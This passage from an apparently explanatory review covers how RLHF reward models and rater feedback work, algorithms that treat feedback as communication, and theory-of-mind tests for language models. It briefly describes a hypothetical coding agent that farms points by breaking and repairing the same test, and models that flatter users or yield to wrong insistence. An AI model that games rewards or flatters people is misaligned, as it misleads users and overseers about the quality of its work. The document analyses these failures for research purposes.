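If a pooled reward model represents an average person, whom does that person resemble? In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) gave survey questions to seven open reward models. Each model scored every available answer to each question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with how people had answered. One dataset came from Pew Research Center surveys and covered 493 questions and 60 demographic groups.

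How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, but the ranking of groups by how well they were matched varied much less, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Adding a description of a person to the prompt, such as their sex or age, barely moved the scores toward the answers of that person's group, and most models matched people better without it. Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, and newer reward models may behave differently.

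This result does not show that Southerners did the rating. It also depends on how widely a model spreads its scores, because the scores are converted into percentages. A model that gives nearly equal scores will tend to resemble whichever groups have members who disagree most with each other.

There is also evidence that some of a reward model's opinions come from the language model it is built on rather than from raters. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models, each built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, to score words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of these models on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama model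 to variations of "Freedom".

Across all ten, the Llama models tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma models to words about relationships. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that the underlying language models assign to these words before any training on ratings. When they trained their own reward models from the two families on the same data with the same settings, the difference appeared again and was hard to remove with more ratings.

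The pretrained network supplies something like the prior in the worked example, and the ratings only revise it. So a reward model's scores reflect its pretraining as well as its raters. The steady ranking of groups that Elle found could come from similar raters, similar pretraining text, or both, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

### The rater's state of mind

People also judge differently from one hour to the next. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, add a term $s$ for the rater's state, such as their mood and attention, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

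$$p_s(A\succ B\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,A\mid s)-r(x,B\mid s)\big)$$

The reward model never receives $s$, so it fits the average over the raters' states. If those states affect choices in random directions, the effects cancel as ratings accumulate, but an effect that consistently favors one kind of answer remains. Suppose 20% of ratings come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick a soothing answer. An even split then becomes 53 to 47 in favor of the soothing answer, however many ratings the developer collects.

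The fitted gap between the scores moves from 0 to $\log(0.53/0.47)$, about 0.12. Reinforcement learning can amplify the effect of this small shift. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength $\lambda$, for moving away from the starting model. If training reaches its optimum, a change of $\Delta r$ in the gap multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$. A shift of 0.12 therefore raises the odds by 13% if $\lambda$ is 1, and more than triples them if $\lambda$ is 0.1.

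Raters who share a manager, a schedule and a queue of upsetting material may also shift together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, carry about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average shift harder to measure, but not larger. Reward models are usually checked by how well they predict ratings held back from training, but this check would not reveal the problem if the same strained people supplied those ratings.

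They hypothesize that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that validate a person's feelings immediately and delay advice. They derive five predictions from this. The preference should grow with a rater's exposure to distressing content. The trained language model should show the pattern most strongly on prompts about grief or loneliness, and models whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most on those prompts. The affected models should also validate more than they redirect, and should offer support more often than they refuse when a prompt is borderline under a safety rule.

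Almost all of this is still a proposal. The paper contains no ratings and no measurements of raters, and the percentages above are illustrations. The evidence that this sort of work causes strain comes mainly from content moderators, who look at violent and abusive material all day. Much less is known about people who compare chatbot answers. The planned pilot study would use 200 prompts to compare three stages in the training of Tulu 3, an open model. It would test whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable, but it could not show that strain caused anything. Only the prediction about exposure concerns raters directly, and testing it requires records that companies hold. If the shift exists, the arithmetic is right, but nobody has published a figure for how big the shift is in practice.

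Ordinary tiredness seems more likely than trauma to affect ratings, and the worked example shows how it could. Suppose that late in the day only 40% of the raters catch the missing sort, instead of 50%, and 40% miss it. The confident wrong answer now wins 58% of comparisons and gets a higher score than the right one, even though nobody's values have changed and 80% of the raters still want correct code.

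### What the rater thought the answer did

In that example, tiredness makes ratings less reliable by changing what raters notice. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose accounting for what raters believe the AI did. A developer who knew this could apply each rating to the behaviour the rater believed had occurred instead of the actual behaviour.

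They assume that a rater cares about a set of features and gives each a positive or negative value. The rating is the sum of those values, each weighted by how strongly the rater believes the feature is present. The true worth of the answer, by the rater's own standards, is the same sum weighted by how strongly each feature is actually present. A belief model specifies the features, how strongly each is present in any piece of behaviour, and how strongly the rater believes it is present. It can also rule out some values in advance.

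For the median function, two features are enough: "contains an error" and "sounds confident". Suppose the rater gives a confident wrong answer 2 points without noticing the error. Confidence must then be worth 2 to the rater, but the rating contains no information about how they value errors, because they didn't notice one. Now suppose the rater sees another confident answer, notices its error, and gives it −1. Since confidence is worth 2, an error must be worth −3. The developer can then regrade the first answer at $2-3=-1$, whereas an ordinary reward model would have learned to score it 2. If the rater had given the second answer 2 points as well, errors would be worth 0, meaning that the rater likes confidence and doesn't mind errors.

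Lang and Forré give a similar example with four features of computer code, one of which is a security vulnerability. The rater judges four samples and overlooks the only vulnerability among them. The ratings are then consistent with any value the rater might place on vulnerabilities, including a positive one, so a developer could infer from sincere feedback that the rater likes insecure code. The problem goes away if the rater also judges one sample whose vulnerability they notice.

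They call what remains undetermined the *ambiguity*, and characterise it exactly:

$$\text{ambiguity}=\Lambda(\ker E\cap V)$$

$E$ is the map from feature values to ratings, and its kernel, $\ker E$, contains every change to the values that would leave all the ratings the same. $V$ is the set of values allowed in advance, and $\Lambda$ converts the changes in $\ker E$ that $V$ allows into differences in true worth. When there are no such differences, the belief model is *complete* and the ratings determine what the rater wants. Roughly, this requires that the rater sometimes notices each kind of problem and that the developer knows when, so the rater doesn't always have to be right.

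That second requirement is demanding because the belief model is the outside assumption that, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued, no amount of behaviour can supply. Lang and Forré point out that a trivial belief model always exists. It has a single feature, "goodness", and fits any ratings, but the developer would already have to know what the rater values to write it down. A belief model is useful only if it is easier to obtain than the rater's values themselves.

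Since nobody has a list of the concepts a rater thinks in, Lang and Forré weaken the requirement. One belief model *covers* another if it can reproduce every combination of true worth and ratings that the other can. A developer who has a complete model that covers the rater's real one can infer the rater's values correctly without identifying the real one. In one of their examples, a rater watches a hand press a button on a two-by-two grid, and doesn't care which way round the grid is. A model that treats mirror-image positions as different situations still covers this rater. But the rater sees the grid only from below and can't tell some mirror images apart, so the ratings are also consistent with one position being good and its reflection bad. The developer can remove this ambiguity by assuming that mirror images have equal value.

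Their practical proposal is to get a covering model from a foundation model, a large pretrained network such as a language model, by using its activations as the features. This relies on evidence that networks often represent human concepts as directions in activation space, which would allow a weighted sum to translate the network's features into the rater's. The procedure needs two versions of the network, one that fully understands the behaviour and one that shares the rater's blind spots. The developer trains a linear probe on the activations of the version with blind spots to predict the ratings, then attaches the same probe to the version with full understanding and uses its output as the reward.

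The difficulty is making the version with blind spots. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the network to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using a copy from earlier in its training, when it was less capable. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and it looks like the weakest. A network can write as though it had missed an error while its activations still represent the error, and they cite research in which probes recovered the truth from a network whose output was false. If that happened here, an "error" feature would accompany high ratings, and the probe might learn to reward errors. An earlier copy would lack some knowledge, but there's no reason to expect its gaps to match those of a person in a hurry.

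The problem is easier when the rater lacked some information. If raters saw an answer without its test results, the developer can train the reward model on the answer alone, then include the test results when the model scores new answers. This needs no simulated blind spots and is close to what developers already do. It wouldn't help with the missing sort, which raters could see.

The paper has no experiments, and its mathematics assumes for convenience that values add up linearly and that raters give exact numbers. With ordinary comparisons, the theory can recover true worth up to a harmless constant only if the total strength of the features is the same for every answer, which isn't generally true of activations. Still, the paper shows that more comparisons that raters can't judge add no information about errors, while a few in which raters notice the error can change how the developer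 should interpret all the rest. It also proposes an unusual use for a language model's representation of its raters, which is to correct their feedback.

### What a rating is for

All of this assumes that the developer is trying to find out what raters want. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers rarely say whether this is their aim, and distinguishes three roles that a rater's judgement could play.

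In the role Coyne calls *extension*, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every answer themselves. The InstructGPT researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose contractors partly by how well the contractors' labels agreed with their own. On this view, a rater who chooses the confident wrong answer has made a mistake if the designers would have chosen differently, and the designers may overrule the choice. Whether the rater missed the error or likes confidence affects only what to do about the rater. Better instructions might help someone who likes confidence imitate the designers, while someone who misses errors needs more time or a way to run the code.

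Alternatively, the judgement could count as *evidence* about something the designers don't know. If they want to know whether the function works, a rating from someone who didn't run the code is weak evidence, and a rating based on how confident the answer sounds doesn't address the question. Asking more people who rate this way wouldn't help. Condorcet's jury theorem, the standard argument for trusting majorities on factual questions, requires each voter to be right more often than not, and the crowd in the worked example is right exactly half the time. The remedy is to recruit programmers. If the designers instead want to know what people like, a preference for confidence is just what they wanted to learn about, and they should keep the split between raters rather than reduce it to a majority verdict.

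The third role is *authority*. Here the raters act as a small legislature whose decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers think it wrong. Coyne doesn't think a lone contractor has this authority. It would take a random or representative group, and designers who had agreed to be bound by its decision. A legislature's vote normally stands even if some members misread the bill, so if authority applied to the median function, a majority for the confident answer would count whatever the raters' reasons. That seems absurd when the question is whether code works, and Coyne agrees that factual accuracy calls for evidence. Authority suits questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree, such as whether a language model should take a stance on a political controversy.

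These roles call for different raters, instructions and checks. Removing people who disagree with the designers makes sense for extension but defeats the purpose of authority. Coyne also suspects that vague instructions lead raters to choose different roles for themselves. The InstructGPT contractors had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but weren't clearly told whether to apply the company's standard, the public's or their own. If they chose different standards, the pooled rater is an average over people who were answering different questions, and part of their disagreement comes from that rather than from differences in taste or attention.

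Coyne recommends splitting the task up and collecting each kind of judgement separately. For the median function, programmers or a test suite would judge correctness, and the designers could decide how warm the answer should sound. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh a friendly tone against a missing sort, and Coyne accepts that this raises the same question of whose judgement should settle it. Developers who train one reward model on overall preference also make this choice, by adopting whatever balance their raters happened to strike.

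## Feedback as reinforcement and feedback as communication

Suppose the novice discovers that the median function fails on an unsorted list and clicks thumbs-down on the answer that called it correct. A human tutor would wonder whether the novice was objecting to the false claim, the gushing tone or the length. Such a click is evaluative feedback, meaning praise, blame or a score given for something already done. According to the reinforcement hypothesis, this feedback teaches by making the preceding behaviour more or less likely. According to the communication hypothesis, it is a message about what the teacher wants, which the learner has to interpret. Experiments suggest that people tend to give feedback as a message, but training a language model on scores usually treats it as reinforcement.

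### What a score does to the weights

The basic method for training on scores is the policy-gradient update. A learner's policy is its rule for choosing actions. For a language model, this is the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Once the model has produced an answer and a grader has given it the score $R$, the training program changes the weights by

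$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The last factor, the gradient of the answer's log-probability, is the direction to move the weights to make that answer more likely. The baseline $b$ is roughly the score the model's answers to this prompt usually get, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The update makes an answer more likely if it scores above the baseline and less likely if it scores below.

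In a toy example, a model has one adjustable number for each of two answers. It has an 80% chance of telling the novice that the function works and a 20% chance of pointing out the missing sort. The novice would give the first answer a thumbs-down (−1) and the second a thumbs-up (+1), so the average score, which serves as the baseline, is −0.6. With a step size of 1, a thumbs-down lowers the wrong answer's probability only from 80% to 77%, because −1 is just 0.4 below the baseline. A thumbs-up is 1.6 above the baseline, so it raises the right answer's probability from 20% to 76%.

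The formula has no term for who gave the score or why. A thumbs-down changes the weights in the same way whether it comes from the novice, an expert or a rater who misread the answer. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so in this simple form the same number multiplies the gradient for every token, whether it belongs to the greeting, the code or the false claim. If the novice disliked only the tone, the update also makes any correct code in that answer less likely. Over thousands of answers these errors tend to cancel, because correct code also appears in answers that score well. The model then learns a regularity in the scores, which may not match anyone's reason for giving them.

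Training also has no step in which the model could ask what the rater meant. The training program uses the score to adjust the weights after the answer is complete. The model never receives the score as input, so it can't respond to it, and the only effect is a slight change in how the model answers everyone.

The update can still affect how the model uses its information about people, because the gradient depends on the computation that produced the answer. If the model agreed with the novice because it represented them as hoping for agreement, a high score strengthens the connection between that representation and agreeing, even though the score contains no information about the novice.

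### What the teacher might have meant

A learner that treats feedback as communication performs inverse inference on its teacher. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, formalise this with Bayes' rule, applied to possible lessons:

$$P(\pi^*\mid h)\;\propto\;P(\pi^*)\prod_i P(f_i\mid s_i,a_i,\pi^*)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the behaviour the teacher wants, and $h$ is the history of feedback $f_i$ for actions $a_i$ in situations $s_i$. For each behaviour the teacher might want, the learner computes how probable this feedback would be.

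Suppose a teacher wants either correct answers or short ones, and gives feedback that fits the aim 90% of the time. A thumbs-down for a long, wrong answer fits both aims, so it doesn't help the learner choose between them. If a long, correct answer then gets a thumbs-up, the odds that the teacher wants correct answers rise from even to 9 to 1. The learner can use this inference in any later answer. A policy-gradient update would make the first answer less likely and the second more likely, and its effect on other answers would depend on how the network generalises.

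Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue on theoretical grounds that a learner gets more out of feedback by interpreting it. In one example, a mother scolds her toddler for climbing onto a chair, from which he could reach the kitchen counter and a knife. If he wonders why she scolded him, he can work out that the counter and the knife are off limits too, without being punished for touching either. In another, a mentor praises a student for writing short, clear sentences. The habit should fade once the mentor stops reading the student's work if the praise was only a reward, but it can last if the praise told the student something about good writing.

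### The dog that never goes in

The two hypotheses predict the same behaviour when the lesson is a single choice, such as pressing one lever, but different behaviour when it is a sequence of steps. Suppose a teacher wants a dog to walk to a door, and gives +2 for every step towards it and −1 for every step back. A dog that takes one step forward and one step back ends up where it started with a net gain of 1, and it can repeat this forever. Going through the door earns a final +2 and ends the game. A dog that only wants to maximise reward may therefore never go in, but one that takes each +2 to mean "this step is right" will, because those steps lead through the door.

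The reward-maximiser has to care about the future for this to happen. Let $\gamma$ be the weight it gives to a reward that comes one step later. Standing in front of the door, it can take 2 now, or it can keep stepping back and forth, which is worth

$$-1+2\gamma-\gamma^2+2\gamma^3-\dots=\frac{2\gamma-1}{1-\gamma^2}$$

The loop has the higher value once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.82, and at $\gamma=0.9$ its value is 4.2. The teacher could remove the loop by raising the step-back penalty to 2, or by rewarding only the step through the door. Someone who thinks of the dog as a reward-maximiser should therefore avoid such loops, or at least repair them.

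In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested whether people use feedback as reinforcement or as communication. They asked 39 people online to help train virtual dogs to reach a house by following a path and staying out of the garden. Each participant saw all 24 possible moves on a nine-tile map, each made by a different dog. Participants responded to each move on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats. The researchers coded these responses from −1 to +1.

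One six-step loop took a dog three steps along the path and then back to the start through the garden. For 36 of the 39 participants, the feedback along this loop added up to a net gain for the dog, by 1.20 on average. About nine in ten said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing, so most didn't think the dogs were indifferent to later rewards. Only one participant gave feedback that looked designed for a reward-maximiser. Seventeen rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the communication hypothesis predicts. Another 17 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction. Neither hypothesis had predicted this pattern, which would let a reward-maximiser collect treats by pacing up and down the path.

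In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight game days. The dog's moves did not depend on their feedback, and improved until it walked the route perfectly. On the last day it walked the loop, and 24 of the 37 gave it a net gain for doing so. The 2019 paper reanalyses both experiments and adds several more. In one of these, 41 people watched seven perfect days before the loop, and their average total feedback for the loop no longer differed reliably from zero. People cut back on praise once a learner has mastered something, which counts somewhat against the simplest version of the communication hypothesis. But they still praised individual correct steps, so other loops may still have earned a net gain.

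The most informative experiments used virtual dogs that learned from people's feedback. Ho and colleagues ran three of these, with 180 participants each. Some dogs ran algorithms that maximised reward, and others inferred the target behaviour with Bayes' rule. After ten game days, both kinds had mostly learned to stay on the path, but people were much better at getting the second kind to go into the house. The reward-maximisers tended to go back for more praise, and the better an algorithm was at maximising reward, the worse people usually did at training it. A simulated teacher that gave a large reward for reaching the house and punished wrong moves eventually taught every algorithm the task. Real people didn't reduce the rewards, even when they saw their dogs repeatedly going back for praise. The result was similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without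 walking on a white carpet.

These experiments are good evidence that people's feedback doesn't suit a reward-maximiser, but weaker evidence that people deliberately send messages, because loops are hard to foresee. Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning create them by mistake. The participants' persistence in the last experiments makes simple oversight less likely, but some may have noticed the problem without knowing how to fix it. The experiments also studied only teachers, so they don't show whether real children or dogs interpret praise as a message. Both hypotheses may be partly true, since praise would be a strange way to say "correct" if it weren't also pleasant.

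Sarin and Cushman (2023), in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, found more direct signs that teachers think about the learner's beliefs. Their 243 participants had to guide a learner to one target among 64 objects, which differed in six features such as shape and colour, using only ratings from "very bad" to "very good". The learner was in fact a program whose first three choices were the same for everyone. They matched the target in no features, then in shape, then in shape and colour. The fourth choice always matched the target in two features, but which two varied. On a scale from −2 to 2, its average rating was −0.27 when the learner kept the correct shape, −0.93 when it kept only the colour, and −1.32 when it dropped both and matched two new features.

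All three choices were equally close to the target and worth the same number of points. The teachers seem to have responded to what the learner appeared to have understood, and they gave their harshest ratings to a learner who appeared to have forgotten the earlier lesson. A reward model given only the chosen object could not explain these differences.

### Algorithms that treat feedback as a comment

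Programmers who wanted people to train robots and software encountered the loops early on, and some built learners that don't add up feedback. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced an influential one called TAMER, which learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction, ignoring everything that might follow. In the door example, TAMER always predicts +2 for a step forward and −1 for a step back, so the dog walks straight in. This works because a human trainer has usually already considered where a step leads. But TAMER can't use one piece of feedback to plan a longer route.

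TAMER, like a reward model, predicts what a person will think of an action. It assumes that this opinion depends only on the action and the situation, but MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that it also depends on how well the learner was already performing. They told online participants that a virtual dog was already bad, alright or good at reaching a goal, and for two rounds the dog behaved accordingly. In the third round every dog took the same mediocre route. The first step counted as progress for the bad dog, and participants gave it an average of +9.8 on a scale from −50 to 50. The same step averaged −18.3 for the alright dog and −10.8 for the good one.

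This suggests that people judge an action against what the learner normally does. Reinforcement learning has a name for that comparison, the *advantage*:

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then continuing as usual, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the value of behaving as usual from $s$ onward. The action's advantage is the first value minus the second. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 1 and 2. The middle action has an advantage of about +1 for a learner that nearly always takes the worst action, but about −1 once the learner has switched to the best. The best action's advantage shrinks to zero as the learner adopts it, which fits the way people gradually stop praising a behavior as it is learned.

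MacGlashan and colleagues built this into an algorithm called COACH, which treats the trainer's feedback as an estimate of the advantage and uses it directly in the policy-gradient update. They used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which describes a version called Deep COACH, gives the update as the feedback multiplied by the gradient of the action's log-probability. This is the formula from the start of this section, with the trainer's feedback in place of $R-b$. COACH avoids the loops because it assumes each piece of feedback already takes the future into account, so the learner does not try to accumulate feedback over time. The same equation can therefore be used with feedback meant as a comment, provided the programmer is right about what the number means. But COACH, like TAMER, does not try to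 infer why the trainer approved.

*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) comes closest to describing a learner with a model of its teacher. It reports that trainers differ in when they give no feedback. Of 227 participants, 93 usually responded to both correct and incorrect actions. Another 125 usually rewarded correct actions and ignored incorrect ones, so their silence implied that an action was wrong. Six usually punished incorrect actions and ignored correct ones, and three rarely responded at all.

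Their algorithm, SABL, gives each trainer three parameters. One is the probability $\varepsilon$ of misjudging an action, and the other two are the probabilities of staying silent after an action the trainer considers correct ($\mu^+$) or incorrect ($\mu^-$). The chance of silence is then

$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{correct})=(1-\varepsilon)\mu^++\varepsilon\mu^-$$

$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{incorrect})=\varepsilon\mu^++(1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

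If the trainer misjudges 10% of actions ($\varepsilon=0.1$) and is silent after 10% of the actions they think correct and 90% of those they think incorrect, silence follows 18% of the correct actions and 82% of the incorrect ones. Each silence then multiplies the odds that the action was wrong by about 4.6. If the trainer is equally likely to be silent in both cases, silence provides no evidence. A second version, I-SABL, isn't given the trainer's habits in advance, and infers them from the history of feedback along with what the trainer is trying to teach.

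In user studies, people taught a cartoon dog to chase rats away from a cornfield. SABL, set up for trainers who respond to most actions, learned the task perfectly in 53% of sessions, against 17% and 19% for two algorithms that treated feedback as a numerical reward. In a second study with more experienced dog trainers, who more often used only rewards, I-SABL learned the task perfectly in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The gain came from modelling the person who gave the feedback, although only 26 people in the second study finished training at least one dog, and the task had only twelve situations and four possible moves.

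The same reasoning would apply to chatbot ratings. If a user clicks thumbs-up whenever an answer helps, and never otherwise, an unrated answer probably disappointed them. A developer who trains only on the clicks discards this information.

### Scores and corrections for a language model

It is unclear how far results about dogs on a path apply to language models. In InstructGPT's training, the model gave one answer to a prompt and got one score, so there was no loop to exploit. Loops become possible when a model acts over many steps and receives rewards along the way. A coding agent that gained 2 points for every failing test it repaired and lost 1 for every test it broke could earn points indefinitely by breaking and repairing the same test.

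Raters also differ from dog trainers. A contractor who ranks several answers to a prompt compares them with one another, so the model's past behaviour should affect the feedback less than it did for the virtual dogs. The contractor may not think of the task as teaching. A thumbs-up from a regular user is more like the dog trainer's praise. A user who has stopped expecting working code may give a thumbs-up to a function that nearly works, and a reward model trained on that feedback would learn that such code is good.

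Users can also write what they think. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, a paper on teaching machines through ordinary language, lists commands, counterfactuals, encouragement and explicit preferences among the forms this takes. If the novice replies "this breaks on unsorted lists, and please skip the compliments", the language model gets something very different from a score:

| | Score used in training | Written correction in conversation |
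|---|---|---|
| Identity | The update treats all raters alike | The correction sits beside everything else this user has written |
| Reasons | A number gives none | The user can state them |
| Asking back | The model has no chance to | The model can ask in its next reply |
| Memory | The change lasts, but only as a shift in behaviour towards everyone | The model can refer to the exact words, but only while they remain in its context |
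| Relationship | The rater usually judges answers meant for somebody else | The person who complains also receives the revised answer |

A model can interpret feedback only if the feedback enters the network as input. If the novice typed "2 out of 10" into the chat, the model could interpret that as well, and ask why it lost eight points. But a model that can interpret a correction may still respond badly to it. For example, it may simply give in to a user who wrongly insists that the function works.

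The main weakness of written corrections is that they disappear with the conversation. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, proposed a way of keeping them. Their method records the language model's activations during its first reply in a conversation and again during a reply that follows the user's comments. It subtracts the first from the second and averages the differences over all of the user's conversations:

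$$v_u=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(h_s^{\text{after}}-h_s^{\text{first}}\big)$$

When the user asks something new, the method adds a multiple of $v_u$ to the activations. The weights stay the same, and the prompt doesn't need to include the old conversations. The idea is that a single revision may concern only the current topic, but repeated requests for missing steps will shift the activations in a consistent direction.

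To test it, Wang and colleagues had a language model play 40 users, each based on a public LinkedIn profile. Each simulated user held 60 conversations with each of two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which never saw the profile. A third model, which did see it, compared answers on ten new topics without knowing which method had produced them. The best version of UPSHIFT raised the smaller model's Elo rating from 1364 to 1605 and the larger model's from 1342 to 1592. A gap of 240 points corresponds to winning about four comparisons in five. Subtracting $v_u$ instead of adding it worked much worse.

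It is less clear how much of this improvement is personal. For five of the users, the team also tried directions taken from other users, and the user's own direction beat these by only 32 to 72 points on the smaller model and 37 to 105 on the larger one. Most of the gain over the unsteered model therefore seems to come from changes that many of these users would have liked, although Wang and colleagues conclude that the gains come from a direction matched to the user. The users' tastes are also somewhat artificial. The profiles list jobs and qualifications but not what kind of answers the users prefer, so the simulating model had to guess, and the judging model may have made similar guesses.

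UPSHIFT keeps the user's identity and a kind of memory, but not the reasons behind the feedback. If the novice wanted short answers only when reading on a phone, the average can't represent that condition. The language model also interprets the complaint before UPSHIFT does anything, when it reads the complaint and revises its reply. The vector stores the result, including any misunderstanding, and can't be queried about what the user meant. Wang and colleagues also warn that users may prefer flattery or unwarranted confidence, which this method would then supply.

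### Can a score in training be a message too?

The contrast between scores and messages might seem too sharp for models that reason in writing before they answer. Some of these models show evidence of considering their grader while they work, for example in the descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues decoded during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. Suppose a model reasons that a hidden test will probably run the median function, so it adds the missing sort and gets a high score. The model formed a hypothesis about what the grader would reward, and training in a sense confirmed it.

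The model can't interpret the score for the answer it is writing, because the score comes later. But the update does act on the hypothesis. If $g$ is the model's written guess about the grader and $y$ is its answer, then

$$\log\pi_\theta(g,y\mid x)=\log\pi_\theta(g\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y\mid g,x)$$

The same factor, $R-b$ (reward minus baseline), multiplies the gradient of both terms, one for the model's guess about its graders and one for its answer, so a high score makes both more likely. Over many tasks, training selects among these guesses, and this can look a lot like inferring what the graders want.

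However, Bayes' rule favours guesses that predicted the feedback, while the policy gradient favours guesses that led to high-scoring answers. For example, a model might guess that a hidden test checks for sorting when the grader is actually a careful reader who notices missing sorts. The guess is false, but it produces a good answer, so training strengthens it. Training can also weaken a true guess, as when a model correctly expects a test with a very long list, attempts a faster algorithm, introduces a bug and fails. True beliefs about graders are probably more useful on average, so the two processes should often agree, but a high score does not prove that the model has understood its grader.

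The objection is stronger when feedback appears during the task. If a coding agent sees that a test has failed and can try again, the failure report is part of its input, and the agent can interpret it much as it would a user's complaint. Reinforcement learning then rewards the agent for interpreting such reports well. A single training run can therefore contain both kinds of feedback, since the final score updates the weights and the agent reads the intermediate reports as messages.

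Even so, a model can reason about its grader without treating the feedback as communication, because a reward-maximiser also benefits from predicting what will score well. The coding agent that breaks and repairs the same test may have an excellent model of its grader, and may even represent that the developer wanted working software. The communication hypothesis concerns whether the agent acts on what the developer meant or on what earns points. Persistence after feedback stops, as in the case of the student and the mentor, can't settle this for a language model, because developers normally freeze the weights after training and the behaviour would persist either way. A better test, like the garden path, would use a task where getting the highest score requires different behaviour from serving the obvious purpose of the scoring.

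## Theory of mind: do language models track what others believe?

To interpret feedback as a message, a learner needs some idea of what the teacher believes as well as what the teacher wants. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict their behaviour. The usual test is a short story in which a character has a false belief.

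In the best-known version, Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is at the playground, his mother eats a piece and puts the rest in a green cupboard. Where will Maxi look for it when he comes home? To answer correctly, a reader has to notice that Maxi missed the move and go by what he last saw, ignoring where the chocolate is now. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told a version of this story to children in the early 1980s. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, but 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds did.

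Maxi has to be wrong about where the chocolate is, because otherwise a reader could answer correctly by reporting its actual location. A careful tester also includes a true-belief version, in which Maxi stays in the kitchen and watches the chocolate being moved. A model that always names the original cupboard would fail this version, even though it would pass every false-belief test.

Saying that a language model has theory of mind might mean that it answers such questions correctly, that it represents Maxi's belief separately from the facts, or that it uses that representation when it decides what to do. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

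### Scores on belief questions

Michal Kosinski started the current dispute in 2023 by proposing that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously in language models. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks for the version of the paper he published in 2024, so the models could not have memorised them. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

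Tomer Ullman responded to the early results by making small changes to the stories. In one standard task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the reader has to say what she thinks is inside. Ullman made the bag transparent, so she could see the popcorn. Several changes like this led GPT-3.5 to attribute a false belief to a character who, in the new version, didn't have one.

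In 2024, Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on many established tests. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them at understanding irony. Critics pointed out that its training data probably included many of these tests. When Chen and colleagues wrote a set of tests from scratch, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on every task.

More recent models do much better on the standard stories. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 1,350 trials of a task that also measures the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to let one's own knowledge influence predictions about someone who lacks it. GPT-5, a model from August 2025, assigned nearly 100% probability to the place where the character would wrongly look, and none to the object's true location. The older GPT-4o was erratic, assigning the expected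 location a probability of 43% when it had not learned where the object really was and about 77% when it had. This is the reverse of the human bias.

A model can correctly predict what a character will do and still be wrong about who believes what. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly predict that Bob will look in the box, but also state that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket, although Bob didn't see her move it. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota et al., 2026) tested for this by asking models to write out all the relevant beliefs in 895 stories. The best model had an F1 score of 61.6%, which penalises both missing and surplus beliefs. When models were given the beliefs and only had to label them, for example as true or false and as private or shared, the best reached 86%. Models had particular trouble working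 out which characters had access to which information.

The 61.6% figure probably understates what models can do, since two people asked to list every belief in a story would also produce different lists. The reference lists came from another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the team chose by comparing candidates with human annotations of 21 stories. Even so, the gap between extracting and labelling beliefs suggests that models are worse at listing everything several characters believe than at judging one belief at a time.

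### Looking for the belief inside the network

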